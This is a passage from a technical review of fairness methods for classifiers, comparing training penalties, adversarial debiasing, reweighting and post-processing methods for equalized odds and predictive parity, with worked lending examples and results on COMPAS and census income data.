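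Error rates are hard for an optimizer to handle as a constraint because they jump when the decision boundary crosses a person's data point. The covariance changes smoothly enough for standard heuristics to work. But it is only a proxy for the error rates because it gives more weight to mistakes farther from the boundary, so it can be zero even when two groups have different error rates.

Zafar and colleagues tested this on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data, with race among the model's inputs. The gaps below are the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points.

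| Model | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | 18 | −30 |
| Covariance limits | 66.1% | 3 | −11 |
| Separate thresholds, after Hardt and colleagues | 64.5% | −1 | −1 |

The covariance limits removed most of both gaps and lowered accuracy by less than one point, while the thresholds removed nearly all of both gaps and lowered accuracy by about two points. Zafar and colleagues think the gap of 11 points remained because the small training set made the covariance hard to estimate.

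The second mechanism is an adversary. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained two models together. The predictor estimates the label, and the adversary sees this estimate and the true label and tries to guess the person's group. If the estimate helps the adversary at all, people with the same label must be getting different predictions in different groups. With L_P as the predictor's loss and L_A as the adversary's, each training step moves the predictor's weights against the direction

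∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A.

The first term improves the prediction. The second removes any part of that improvement that would also help the adversary, and the third makes the adversary's task harder, with a strength set by α. Equalized odds holds if the best possible adversary does no better than with the true label alone. In information terms, the most an adversary can gain from the prediction is I(A;R | Y), the deviation from separation.

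Such training is hard to get right. Zhang and colleagues had to increase α gradually because their models at first often ended up closer to equal approval rates than to equalized odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses two adversaries, one for people with positive labels and one for people with negative labels. These adversaries take as input the model's internal representation of each person rather than its final prediction. If the representations have the same distribution in both groups within each label, every classifier built on them satisfies equalized odds. On a dataset with unbalanced groups and labels, the method was less accurate than competing methods.

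The third mechanism changes only which examples the model is trained on. Models usually learn from small random batches of data, and a group that appears more often in the batches has more influence on the result. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the groups' shares during training. It divides the data into four cells by label and group, and keeps the share of each label fixed. After each pass through the data, it compares the two groups' losses among positives and among negatives. For the label with the larger gap, it shifts a small fixed share of the batch toward the group with the higher loss. A developer can add this to existing code by changing one line.

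Roh and colleagues proved that the procedure approaches the best ratio when there is one gap to close, as in equal opportunity. On COMPAS data grouped by sex, FairBatch cut the gap in TPRs from 24 points to 2 at the same accuracy. Equalized odds requires closing two gaps, and the proof does not cover it. In a test on photographs of faces, with race as the group and age bracket as the label, FairBatch reduced the largest deviation from equalized odds from 31 points to 22 for one network and from 29 to 20 for another. Discarding data until all races were equally common reduced the deviation further but made the networks less accurate. FairBatch also fits its ratios to the training data, so they may work poorly on later data if the link between label and group changes.

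### The cost in predictive value

The impossibility results imply that closing the gaps in error rates will usually open a gap in predictive values. Zhang and colleagues published enough detail to show how large that gap can be. Their model predicted which people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year, and they counted its right and wrong answers for women and men before and after adversarial training. In the test data, 11% of women and 30% of men earned that much. The counts give these rates.

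| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 55% | 55% | 63% | 57% |
| FPR | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| PPV | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |
| FOR | 5% | 6% | 15% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences in error rates were small enough that they could be due to chance. But the gap in PPV grew from two points, which almost met predictive parity, to 26 points. A gap of this size follows from Chouldechova's identity. Men's odds of a high income were 3.5 times women's, and after training, the odds that a positive prediction was correct were 3.3 times as high for men as for women.

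The counts also show how the model equalized the error rates. It marked 195 more women as high earners, but the number it marked correctly rose by only 2, from 325 to 327, and the other 193 were false positives. Among men, it correctly identified 222 fewer high earners. If these predictions decided who got a loan, almost no additional women who could repay would get one.

### When equalized odds is attainable

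Even with unlimited data, a developer may choose a kind of model that cannot satisfy equalized odds. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, worked out when this happens. They first considered deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to people with the same features and group. Such a classifier satisfies equalized odds only under two conditions:

- Each answer occurs in every group.
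- Among people with the same label, the features that lead to a yes are equally common in every group.

A model trained only for accuracy will usually not meet the second condition. One exception is when the features it uses are unrelated to group among people with the same label. Meeting the condition may be impossible when the features take few values. For example, the lender's thresholds allow TPRs of 54%, 78% and 96% for Blue and 9%, 57% and 85% for Green, so none match. Approving some other set of scores in each group does not help either, unless the lender approves everyone or no one.

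Tang and Zhang found the same problem for predictions of a quantity, such as income. In one simple setting with linear relationships, no linear prediction that uses the available feature satisfies equalized odds unless the random variation is normally distributed. Under mild assumptions, however, there is always a randomized rule that uses the features and satisfies equalized odds.

Tang and Zhang also proved that a classifier trained under the constraint, with all the features available, is at least as accurate as one corrected after ordinary training. This is consistent with the optimality of random thresholds, because that result assumes an ideal score. Corrections lose accuracy when they start from something less informative. Suppose the lender had kept only its yes-or-no decisions at the 50% threshold and could reverse some of them at random. The best rule with equalized odds would then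 be 73.4% accurate, compared with 74.3% when the lender has the scores.

### The best accuracy for a given gap

More recently, researchers have looked for the most accurate classifier possible at any permitted gap between groups, so that developers can tell whether a loss of accuracy is unavoidable or caused by their method. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived such classifiers for several criteria. For a single requirement such as equal TPRs, the best rule applies a separate threshold to each group, with randomization if many people score exactly at the threshold. They then extended the analysis to equalized odds.

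They also proved that each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The lender's figures show how uneven these losses can be.

| Largest permitted gap in TPR or FPR | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| No limit | 77.6% |
| 10 points | 76.7% |
| 4 points | 76.2% |
| 0 | 74.3% |

Reducing the TPR gap from 21 points to 4 lowers the lender's accuracy by 1.4 points. Removing the last 4 points lowers it by another 1.9, because the lender then has to start making decisions about Blue applicants worse on purpose.

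Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) bring the theory closer to the neural networks that developers use. In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, they study the best accuracy that a given network design can reach at each level of equalized odds. Earlier estimates of this limit came from randomly reversing a network's answers, but some methods exceeded them. Chai and colleagues explain this by proving that, if the ROC curves have their usual bowed shape, combining reversals with a change of threshold gives higher accuracy for the same gap in error rates. Their own limit assumes only that a fairness constraint cannot make a network more accurate than ordinary training does, either overall or within a group. It is therefore an upper bound, and it is possible that no actual network reaches it. They also dispute an earlier suggestion that equalized odds need not reduce accuracy, because it relied on strong assumptions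 about the data and the classifier.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, found the form of the best classifier when there are many possible outcomes and the group is unknown at the time of the decision. The classifier corrects the probabilities of the outcomes separately for each group. It then averages the results, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to each group, and picks the outcome with the highest average. One of their two algorithms applies this during training and the other afterwards, and both approach the optimum as the data grow. Neither needs to know a person's group when it decides, but the formula relies on an estimate of the group from the person's other features. Whether that satisfies a rule against using group membership is a legal question.

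### Making decisions worse for one group

The lender's example also illustrates the main objection to equalized odds. Accuracy for Blue applicants fell from 78% to 71%, and 105 Blue applicants who would have repaid lost their loans, while no Green applicant gained anything. Hardt and colleagues concede that equalized odds must "classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group".

They answer that the rule gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for that group. Suppose better data gave Green applicants the same ROC curve as Blue ones. The lender would then make 48 more correct decisions among its 2,000 applicants without a fairness rule, and 74 more under equalized odds. The contrast is much greater when the group is small. With 1,000 Blue applicants and 100 Green ones, the gain would be about 5 correct decisions without the rule and 66 with it, because poor data on a few people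 would no longer make the decisions about everyone else less accurate.

This is a good argument where better data exist. If nobody can predict repayment more accurately for the Green group, the incentive achieves nothing, and the lender and creditworthy Blue applicants still share the loss. Hardt and colleagues advise decision makers to invest in better features and data first, and to correct the decisions afterwards only when such investment is no longer possible.

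The objection is also weaker when neither group is much harder to predict. Zafar and colleagues created artificial data for two situations. In the first, the model produced more false positives for one group and more false negatives for the other. Separate thresholds closed both gaps, and accuracy was 79%, compared with 78% originally. In the second, one group had more errors of both kinds, and closing the gaps reduced accuracy from 80% to 67%. COMPAS resembles the first situation, with more false positives for Black defendants and more false negatives for white ones, which helps explain why equalizing error rates there reduced accuracy by only about two points.

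Critics also object that error rates partly depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so a gap between groups doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was treated unfairly. For those who accept error rates as the standard but object to making deliberate mistakes, equal opportunity is the obvious alternative. In the FICO study, it reduced profit by little more than a third as much as equalized odds did, and it still protected those who would have repaid, who have the strongest complaint.

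## Training a model with a penalty on both gaps

Closing the gaps in error rates can greatly widen the gap in predictive values, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' income model. Some widening is unavoidable when base rates differ, but a developer who tolerates small differences in error rates can often reduce it, as the lender with bell-curve scores did by setting a stricter threshold for Green applicants. Compromise is appealing because a model optimized for one criterion may be needlessly bad on the other. However, the first serious attempt at a compromise ended with a recommendation against trying.

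### Calibration with one equal error cost

Soon after the impossibility results appeared, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues asked in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) how much of equalized odds a developer can keep without giving up calibration. Two of them, Kleinberg and Raghavan, had helped prove the impossibility result for scores.

They measured errors with the FNR and FPR for scores, which they call generalized: how far the average score falls below 1 among positives, and how far it rises above 0 among negatives. Because calibrated scores add up to a group's number of positives, the total score of the negatives must equal the total shortfall among the positives. With base rate p, this gives

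p × FNR = (1 − p) × FPR.

Within a group, both rates therefore rise and fall together. They are zero for perfect scores and highest when everyone receives the base rate, which is the least informative calibrated score. The lender with four calibrated score values has these rates:

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized FNR | 31% | 53% |
| Generalized FPR | 31% | 23% |
| FNR if everyone receives the base rate | 50% | 70% |
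| FPR if everyone receives the base rate | 50% | 30% |

Calibrated scores cannot equalize both rates, so Pleiss and colleagues settled for one cost, which can be either rate or a weighted sum of the two. Suppose the lender chooses the plain sum, 0.624 for Blue applicants and 0.760 for Green ones, and has no way to improve the Green scores. It can then equalize the costs only by making the Blue scores worse. The algorithm does this by withholding information: it replaces the scores of randomly chosen Blue applicants with the Blue base rate, 50%. The share of Blue applicants it chooses is

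α = (Green cost − Blue cost) / (Blue cost if everyone receives the base rate − Blue cost).

Here α is (0.760 − 0.624) / (1.000 − 0.624), or 36%. The scores stay calibrated, because half of any random selection of Blue applicants would repay, and removing people at random does not change the share who repay at the other scores.

Blue's FPR and FNR both rise to 38%, and the two groups' costs are now equal. The FNR gap shrinks from 22 points to 15, but the FPR gap grows from 8 to 15. If the lender still approves only people with scores above 50%, it refuses all 362 Blue applicants whose scores it replaced, including about 109 who had a 90% chance of repaying.

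The method works only if the cost for the worse-off group is no higher than the cost of giving everyone in the other group that group's base rate as a score. This lender could not equalize the FNRs alone or the FPRs alone. Equal FNRs would require an FNR of 53% for Blue applicants, but no calibrated score can give them one above 50%. Equal FPRs would require an FPR of 31% for Green applicants, whose limit is 30%.

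Pleiss and colleagues objected to their own algorithm because it achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, and because it places that burden on people chosen at random. Another algorithm might spread the burden more evenly but could not reduce it, because all calibrated solutions with the same base rate and cost have the same two generalized error rates. They also proved that calibrated scores for groups with different base rates can equalize a second, different cost only if the scores are perfect.

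Their experiments covered three situations:

- **Income.** They equalized the FNRs of women and men while keeping calibration, but the difference in FPRs grew.
- **Heart disease.** They compared middle-aged adults with seniors and gave a missed condition three times the weight of a false alarm. The two costs were already almost equal, so the algorithm had little to change.
- **COMPAS.** They tried to equalize FPRs between Black and white defendants. This was impossible, because the scores for white defendants would have had to be worse than giving everyone the base rate.

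For COMPAS, they concluded that the most useful step would be to improve predictions for Black defendants by using more data or more informative features. They generally advised that "it may be advisable to choose only one of these goals". AIF360, a widely used collection of fairness software, nevertheless includes the method. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, lists the method as having no fairness guarantee and notes that it sacrifices performance for one group.

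The 2017 result is a strong argument against requiring both exact calibration and an exactly equal error cost, but a weaker argument against compromise in general. A second theorem in the paper shows that if calibration and two equal costs hold approximately, errors must be approximately zero. But a developer may accept gaps of five or ten points, and may care more about the PPV of decisions than about the calibration of every score.

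### Penalizing whichever gap is larger

Gultchin and colleagues took the opposite view in 2022. They had proved their theorem on small gaps and wanted to know how close ordinary models could get. They objected that a developer who reports only one criterion can pick the one that makes its model look best and leave the others very unequal. They knew of no earlier work that directly tried to balance separation and sufficiency.

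Their proposal was a new loss, meaning a quantity that training tries to make small. For two groups it is

loss = max(TPR gap, FPR gap, PPV gap, FOR gap),

where each gap is an absolute difference between the groups. Taking the largest gap can lead to a different choice from adding the gaps up. Under equalized odds, the four gaps of the lender with bell-curve scores are 0, 0, 18 and 13 points. With the stricter threshold for Green applicants they are 11, 7, 11 and 10. The sum favors equalized odds, at 31 points against about 40, while the maximum favors the compromise, at 11 points against 18.

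Such a loss has the same jumps that led Zafar and colleagues to use a covariance, and it is flat between them. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Where the loss is flat, no small change lowers it, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

The usual remedy is to replace each yes-or-no decision with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a person just above the threshold counts as slightly more than half an approval. Gultchin and colleagues used a version based on the hyperbolic tangent, from a training framework called MAMO that Padh and colleagues had published in 2021. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that curve can be written as

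soft approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 0.5) / τ)).

The constant τ sets how gradual the step is. With τ = 0.05, a score of 90% counts as almost one approval, 60% as 0.88, 30% as 0.02, and 10% as almost zero. For the lender with four score values, adding up these fractions gives the same PPVs as its actual decisions, 78% for Blue applicants and 63% for Green ones.

Counting each person's raw score as a fraction of an approval is simpler but can be badly misleading. For the same lender, it gives PPVs of 69% and 47%, a gap of 22 points instead of 15. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that raw scores can rank models differently from an audit of their real decisions. Suppose everyone in one group scores 51% and everyone in the other scores 49%. With a threshold of 50%, the approval rates differ by 100 points, but the average scores differ by only two. A very small τ brings the soft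 counts closer to the real ones, but it also makes the curve so flat away from the threshold that most people have almost no influence on training.

Gultchin and colleagues used their loss in two ways. In the first, MAMO minimized it together with the ordinary prediction loss. In the second, they trained a model for accuracy alone and then fine-tuned it with the new loss. Ordinary training tends to bring scores close to sufficiency, so the fine-tuning would mainly have to reduce the separation gap. The maximum is a safeguard, because if a predictive-value gap becomes the largest of the four, the training targets that gap next.

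### What the combined loss achieved

They tested the first version on four datasets, training on two-thirds of each:

- COMPAS data, with race as the group. The base rates were 53% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.
- Adult, the census data on incomes that Zhang and colleagues also used, with sex as the group.
- NELS, a survey of 4,743 American students. The label was a grade average of at least As and Bs, the groups were racial, and the smaller one made up 10% of the sample.
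- Color-MNIST, 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was 5 or higher. Gultchin and colleagues colored high digits red and low ones green, then swapped the color with probability 0.3, and used color as the group.

The main comparison was with a constraint on the TPR gap alone, which corresponds to equal opportunity. The results are averages over 40 runs, or 25 for Color-MNIST. The table gives the reported gaps in percentage points.

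| Data and gap | TPR constraint | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, TPR | 9.8 | 9 |
| COMPAS, FPR | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| COMPAS, PPV | 11 | 12 |
| Adult, PPV | 12 | 9.9 |
| Adult, FOR | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| NELS, FPR | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| NELS, PPV | 27 | 20.9 |
| NELS, FOR | 11.5 | 12.4 |

On Color-MNIST, the combined loss kept all four gaps between 3.3 and 4 points. The TPR constraint made the TPR and FOR gaps about one point smaller and the PPV and FPR gaps about one point larger. Models trained with the combined loss were at least as accurate as those trained with the TPR constraint on all four datasets, and slightly less accurate than a model with no constraint.

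These gains are modest. On COMPAS, the largest gap in the table is one point bigger with the combined loss than with the TPR constraint, although the combined loss is meant to reduce the largest gap. The clear improvement is in the PPV gap on NELS, which is still 21 points.

Gultchin and colleagues also trained models to reduce only the larger of the two error-rate gaps, which gives a better comparison for seeing what the predictive values add. On COMPAS, these models had a TPR gap of 6 points, an FPR gap of 4.4 and a PPV gap of 13.4. Including predictive values in the loss therefore lowered the PPV gap by about one point and raised the TPR gap by three. On Adult, they conceded that the error-rate version might be the better choice, since it was more accurate and its results varied much less. On NELS, the error-rate version left a PPV gap of 27 points, so the combined loss had a real advantage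 there.

The results also varied from run to run. On NELS, three of the 40 runs with the combined loss had many errors and very large PPV gaps, and these three account for most of the spread. On Adult, both the combined loss and the TPR constraint had a few runs with unusually high error. Only 24% of the people in that dataset have high incomes, so a model can reach 76% accuracy by predicting a low income for everyone. On Color-MNIST, the TPR constraint was much less stable than the combined loss. A developer would need to train several models and check each on fresh data.

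Gultchin and colleagues also tried other losses, including the sum and the average of all the gaps, and chose the maximum because it gave better trade-offs. Some of those trials used the same datasets as the published results, which may make those results slightly too favorable.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. On COMPAS it reduced the largest gap by about 40% on the training and validation data, while accuracy stayed well above 60%. On Color-MNIST the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the original, and three of its four gaps were smaller. On NELS accuracy stayed the same and the PPV gap fell considerably, but the FPR gap rose by a smaller amount. Gultchin and colleagues left Adult out of this experiment because of its instability.

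### Why PPV is hard to train on

Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *fairret*, trace part of the difficulty to the denominator of the PPV, which changes with every decision. The data fix the denominator of the TPR. There are 300 good Green borrowers whatever the lender does, so each one it approves raises the TPR by a third of a percentage point. But the effect of an approval on the PPV depends on the current PPV. Approving a Green applicant with a 60% chance of repaying lowers a PPV of 63% but would raise a PPV of 55%. A change to the model that helps at one stage of training can therefore hurt at another.

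This also affects how rules combine. If two rules each give both groups equal TPRs, a lender that tosses a coin between them for each applicant still has equal TPRs. In mathematical terms, the classifiers with equal TPRs form a convex set, which makes it much easier to search for the best one. Equal PPVs lack this property. The lender with four score values had two ways of equalizing PPVs, one at 78% and one at 63%:

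| | Blue approved | Blue repaid | Green approved | Green repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV of 78% | 500 | 390 | 50 | 39 |
| PPV of 63% | 720 | 456 | 270 | 171 |
| Coin toss between the two | 610 | 423 | 160 | 105 |

The coin toss gives PPVs of 69% for Blue applicants and 66% for Green ones. The gap reappears because the second rule produces slightly more than half of the Blue approvals but a larger share of the Green ones.

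Buyl and colleagues get around this by fixing a target. If both groups must have a PPV of exactly c, the condition for each group becomes

(1 − c) × good loans − c × bad loans = 0.

The condition now has no denominator and is linear in the decisions. With c = 78%, the lender's 390 good Blue loans contribute 0.22 each and its 110 bad ones subtract 0.78 each, so the total is zero. However, someone has to choose c. Buyl and colleagues set it to the model's current overall PPV and update it during training, without a proof that this process converges. The linear condition also holds for a group in which nobody gets a loan, so a developer has to check for that outcome.

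Training in small batches adds noise, because a method that penalizes gaps has to estimate them from each batch. In a batch of 40 applicants, the lender would approve about five of the 20 Green ones. One default among five loans changes the PPV by 20 points, so the measured PPVs will usually differ even if the true ones are equal. Methods for equalized odds have a milder version of this problem. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) switches off a penalty whenever a batch lacks the cases needed to compute it. With PPV, whether a batch contains enough cases depends on the model as well as the data.

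To measure how much this matters, Buyl and colleagues trained neural networks on four datasets about bank marketing, credit cards, law school and income, with ten random splits of each. They targeted different criteria in separate runs, including equal opportunity and equal PPV. One of their penalties is a smooth approximation of the largest relative gap between any group's rate and the overall rate. Another is the distance from the model's scores to the nearest set of scores that meets the criterion.

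Both penalties reduced TPR gaps with little loss of AUC, and the second did so more efficiently. PPV gaps were difficult to reduce with any method. The first penalty never increased the PPV gap but reduced it less consistently, while the second usually worsened both the PPV gap and the AUC. Overfitting explains part of this, since the first penalty reduced PPV gaps more reliably on the training data than on new data.

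Buyl and colleagues contrast their results with the common view that models often satisfy sufficiency without being trained to do so. The two are compatible because training can produce calibrated scores with almost no added effort, but not equal PPVs in the decisions. Adjusting the decisions of a finished model is easier because it can be done by counting actual approvals, without gradients.

### Newer training methods

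Training research in 2025 and 2026 has made more progress on enforcing a single criterion than on combining the two. Much of it concerns the difference between what a developer penalizes and what an auditor would measure. A few extreme scores can dominate covariance proxies like that of Zafar and colleagues, so *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) replaces them with bounded S-shaped curves that follow the actual decisions more closely. It also imposes hard limits instead of adding a penalty to the loss. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes convex approximations, which guarantee fairness only as the approximation measures it.

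Predictive parity gets less attention in this work. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) covers only separation. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes equal PPV among its measures for evaluating models. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) aims at sufficiency by changing how much each training example counts. *The more the merrier* (2025), a comparison of fairness methods for credit scoring, describes a training method in which the developer chooses a conditional probability to equalize across groups. This can be the PPV, which is the chance of repayment given approval, or an error rate, which is the chance of a wrong decision given the true outcome.

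Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, observe that a fairness penalty can waste accuracy by producing a Pareto-inefficient model, meaning that another model of the same kind would have a lower loss for one group and no higher loss for any other. They tested a penalty that compares predictions for individuals on three employment datasets, with men and women as the groups. As they varied the penalty's strength, the resulting models moved well away from the efficient ones. The lender that met equalized odds by refusing some of its best Blue applicants, without helping any Green ones, was inefficient in the same sense.

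Their method, BADR, searches only among efficient models. It has two levels:

1. Each group receives a weight, and the lower level trains a model to minimize the weighted sum of the groups' losses. Under mild conditions, any model trained this way is efficient.
2. The upper level calculates how a small change in the weights would affect a chosen measure of unfairness, and changes them in the direction that reduces it.

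For large datasets, the algorithm updates the model and the weights together instead of retraining the model after every change to the weights. Tanji and colleagues prove that it converges when the losses and the unfairness measure are sufficiently smooth and the losses are strongly convex, as in regularized logistic regression. The proof does not cover deep neural networks.

Tanji and colleagues compared BADR with other efficient methods, such as giving each group equal weight or minimizing the loss of the worst-off group. On 102 datasets about employment and commuting, BADR averaged 0.295 on the individual measure of unfairness, and the others averaged 0.318 to 0.347. Average accuracy was about 76% for every method. On the employment data, BADR also did better on five group measures, including equalized odds.

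Efficiency limits how far such a method can close a gap. With two groups, the lender can adjust only the weight of Blue applicants relative to Green ones, and there may be no weight that brings the gap to zero. FairBatch is more flexible because it adjusts each group's share separately for positive and negative labels, but that flexibility means it cannot guarantee efficiency.

BADR's software accepts user-defined measures, so a developer could supply a smooth version of Gultchin and colleagues' loss and look for the efficient model whose largest gap is smallest. This would address Pleiss and colleagues' first objection in 2017 by preventing the training from making predictions worse for one group without benefiting another. The difficulties with PPV would remain, and the six measures in Tanji and colleagues' main classification tests do not include predictive parity.

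## Adjusting a trained model to keep both gaps small

Training on the PPV is hard partly because every change to the model also changes the people over whom the PPV is calculated. It is easier to keep the model and change only its decisions. Hardt and colleagues found the best such changes for equalized odds, and Benger and Ligett did the same for sufficiency. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) limit the gaps in error rates and predictive values together.

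### From a ratio to straight lines

The ROCF method represents each group by two numbers, its TPR and its FPR. The lender can reach any point between a group's ROC curve and the diagonal by drawing thresholds at random, so choosing a rule means choosing one point for Blue applicants and one for Green applicants. The number of mistakes is a weighted sum of the four rates. A limit on an error-rate gap, such as "the TPRs may differ by at most 10 points", is also linear in these rates. Minimizing mistakes under such limits is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

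Predictive parity doesn't fit this scheme, because the PPV is a ratio whose denominator, the approval rate, also depends on the TPR and FPR. Jiang and Dobriban get around this with a target. Two PPVs differ by at most δ exactly when some number q lies within δ/2 of both. Once q is fixed, each group's PPV has a lower limit L = q − δ/2 and an upper limit U = q + δ/2. For a group with base rate p, multiplying out the denominator turns these limits into

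[L / (1 − L)] × [(1 − p) / p] × FPR ≤ TPR ≤ [U / (1 − U)] × [(1 − p) / p] × FPR.

On the ROC plot, these are two straight lines through the origin, and the group's point must lie between them.

Buyl and colleagues also fixed a target PPV, but they had to update it during training without knowing whether the process would converge. Jiang and Dobriban can solve the linear program separately for each of 1,000 targets and keep the solution with the fewest mistakes. They prove that the best result over all possible targets solves the original problem, so the search loses accuracy only because the grid has gaps between targets. If the FOR has its own target, the method tries every combination of 100 values for each target. If no solution exists, the method loosens all the limits by the same factor, using the smallest one that makes a solution possible.

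### An example with two groups

The lender with four calibrated score values approves everyone who scores above 50%. Between the groups, its TPRs differ by 21 points, its FPRs by 8 and its PPVs by 15. Suppose it wants all three gaps to be at most 10 points. The highest accuracy it can reach depends strongly on the target it sets for the gaps.

| Target PPV | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 68.9% |
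| 65% | 72.0% |
| 68.3% | 74.2% |
| 70% | 70.9% |
| 75% | 67.6% |

The best target is 68.3%, which a coarse grid search could easily miss. The solution changes decisions about Blue applicants but not Green ones.

| | Blue, before | Blue, after | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 78% | 66% | 57% |
| FPR | 22% | 24% | 14% |
| PPV | 78% | 73% | 63% |
| FOR | 22% | 31% | 18% |

The new Blue point lies well below the Blue ROC curve, so the lender can reach it only by making some decisions at random. Many random rules reach that point, and Jiang and Dobriban look for one that reverses the fewest decisions. Here the lender could first lower the Blue threshold slightly, so that it also approves 18% of the Blue applicants who score 30%. It would then cancel 18% of all Blue approvals by lottery, which reverses 101 of the 1,000 Blue decisions.

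This count is relative to the decisions made with the new threshold. About 135 Blue applicants would get a different decision from the lender's original one. In the published results, too, the share of reversed decisions measures only the added randomness, not the total change. Jiang and Dobriban don't claim that reversing few decisions is the best aim, and their method allows other aims.

The lender could have settled for a smaller improvement and lost much less accuracy. If it refused one in five of the Blue applicants who score 60%, its largest gap would fall from 21 points to 16, and accuracy only from 77.6% to 77.2%. Both groups would stay on their ROC curves. Narrowing the gap from 16 points to 10 lowers accuracy by another three points, because the lender then has to refuse good Blue borrowers while approving more bad ones. Pleiss and colleagues objected to their own method for the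 same reason.

### Three earlier methods

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) had already fixed a range for each group's PPV in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*. Their method, which Jiang and Dobriban call META, was by their account the first to handle predictive parity with a proven guarantee. It estimates how features, group and label are related, then adds a correction to each person's estimated chance of a positive label. The correction depends on how likely a person with those features is to belong to each group and have each label. A convex optimization finds the correction's weights, and the method repeats this for many ranges.

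The guarantee weakens when the estimate is inaccurate. Celis and colleagues used a simple statistical model (Gaussian naive Bayes), and in their COMPAS test the ratio between the groups' shares of wrong positive predictions never rose above about 0.80, where 1 means equality. A version of Hardt and colleagues' thresholds reached 0.98. Celis and colleagues attributed their lower result to the poor fit of their statistical model. When they limited the gaps in both approval rates and PPVs on the Adult income data, accuracy fell from 83% to 44%, below the 76% from predicting a low income for everyone.

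*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) aims for equal approval rates, equalized odds and predictive parity together. Its method, MFOpt, uses integer programming to find the best correction to a trained model's output. The version that Jiang and Dobriban tested flips decisions at random, with probabilities that differ by group.

Jiang and Dobriban argue that this version starts from the wrong decisions, because it sets each group's threshold at that group's median score. The lender would then approve half of the Green applicants, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 37%. Cancelling approvals at random to bring the FPR back to 14% would reduce the TPR to 30%, whereas a plain threshold gives a TPR of 57% at the same FPR.

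LPP, a 2024 method by Xian and Zhao, avoids random flips. In the yes-or-no case, it sets a separate threshold for each group. It handles only linear requirements, such as equalized odds or equal approval rates, so it cannot control the PPV.

### Results on COMPAS and income data

Jiang and Dobriban compared the methods on 5,278 Black and white defendants from the COMPAS data and on ACSIncome, a census survey of about 1.66 million Americans that records whether each person earns more than $50,000. They trained a small neural network on 30% of the data, adjusted its decisions on 35% and tested them on the rest, with 50 random seeds. ROCF, META and MFOpt had to keep the gaps in the share marked positive, the TPR, the FPR and the PPV each within 5 points. The version of LPP shown here aimed only at equalized odds. The table gives average gaps in percentage points. For five groups, the gap is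 the largest difference between any two.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Share marked positive | TPR | FPR | PPV | FOR | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, unadjusted | 68% | 28 | 27 | 19 | 7 | 3 | 0% |
| COMPAS, ROCF | 61% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 6% |
| COMPAS, META | 50% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 0% |
| COMPAS, MFOpt | 63% | 26 | 25 | 21 | 8 | 7 | 13% |
| COMPAS, LPP | 67% | 10 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 8 | 0% |
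| Income by sex, unadjusted | 79% | 17 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 0% |
| Income by sex, ROCF | 75% | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 2% |
| Income by sex, META | 79% | 11 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 9 | 0% |
| Income by sex, MFOpt | 74% | 20 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 7 | 6% |
| Income by sex, LPP | 78% | 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 0% |
| Income, five racial groups, unadjusted | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0% |
| Income, five racial groups, ROCF | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 23 | 3% |
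| Income, five racial groups, LPP | 78% | 12 | 6 | 6 | 33 | 14 | 0% |

ROCF's average gaps exceeded the limits by at most 2 points in all three tests, but it lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy. Little of this loss seems to come from the search, because when Jiang and Dobriban gave their program the test data, it found rules at most about one point more accurate.

LPP lost only about one point of accuracy, but because it also ignores predictive values, the PPV gap doubled on COMPAS and rose from 23 to 33 points across racial groups. META kept all four average gaps small on COMPAS, but they varied greatly between runs. Its accuracy there was 50%, which is what one would expect if it usually marked almost nobody as likely to reoffend. It did much better on the income data grouped by sex, with error-rate gaps of 3 points, a PPV gap of 11 points and no loss of accuracy. MFOpt may have been at a disadvantage,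 because its solver sometimes returned invalid probabilities that Jiang and Dobriban had to rescale.

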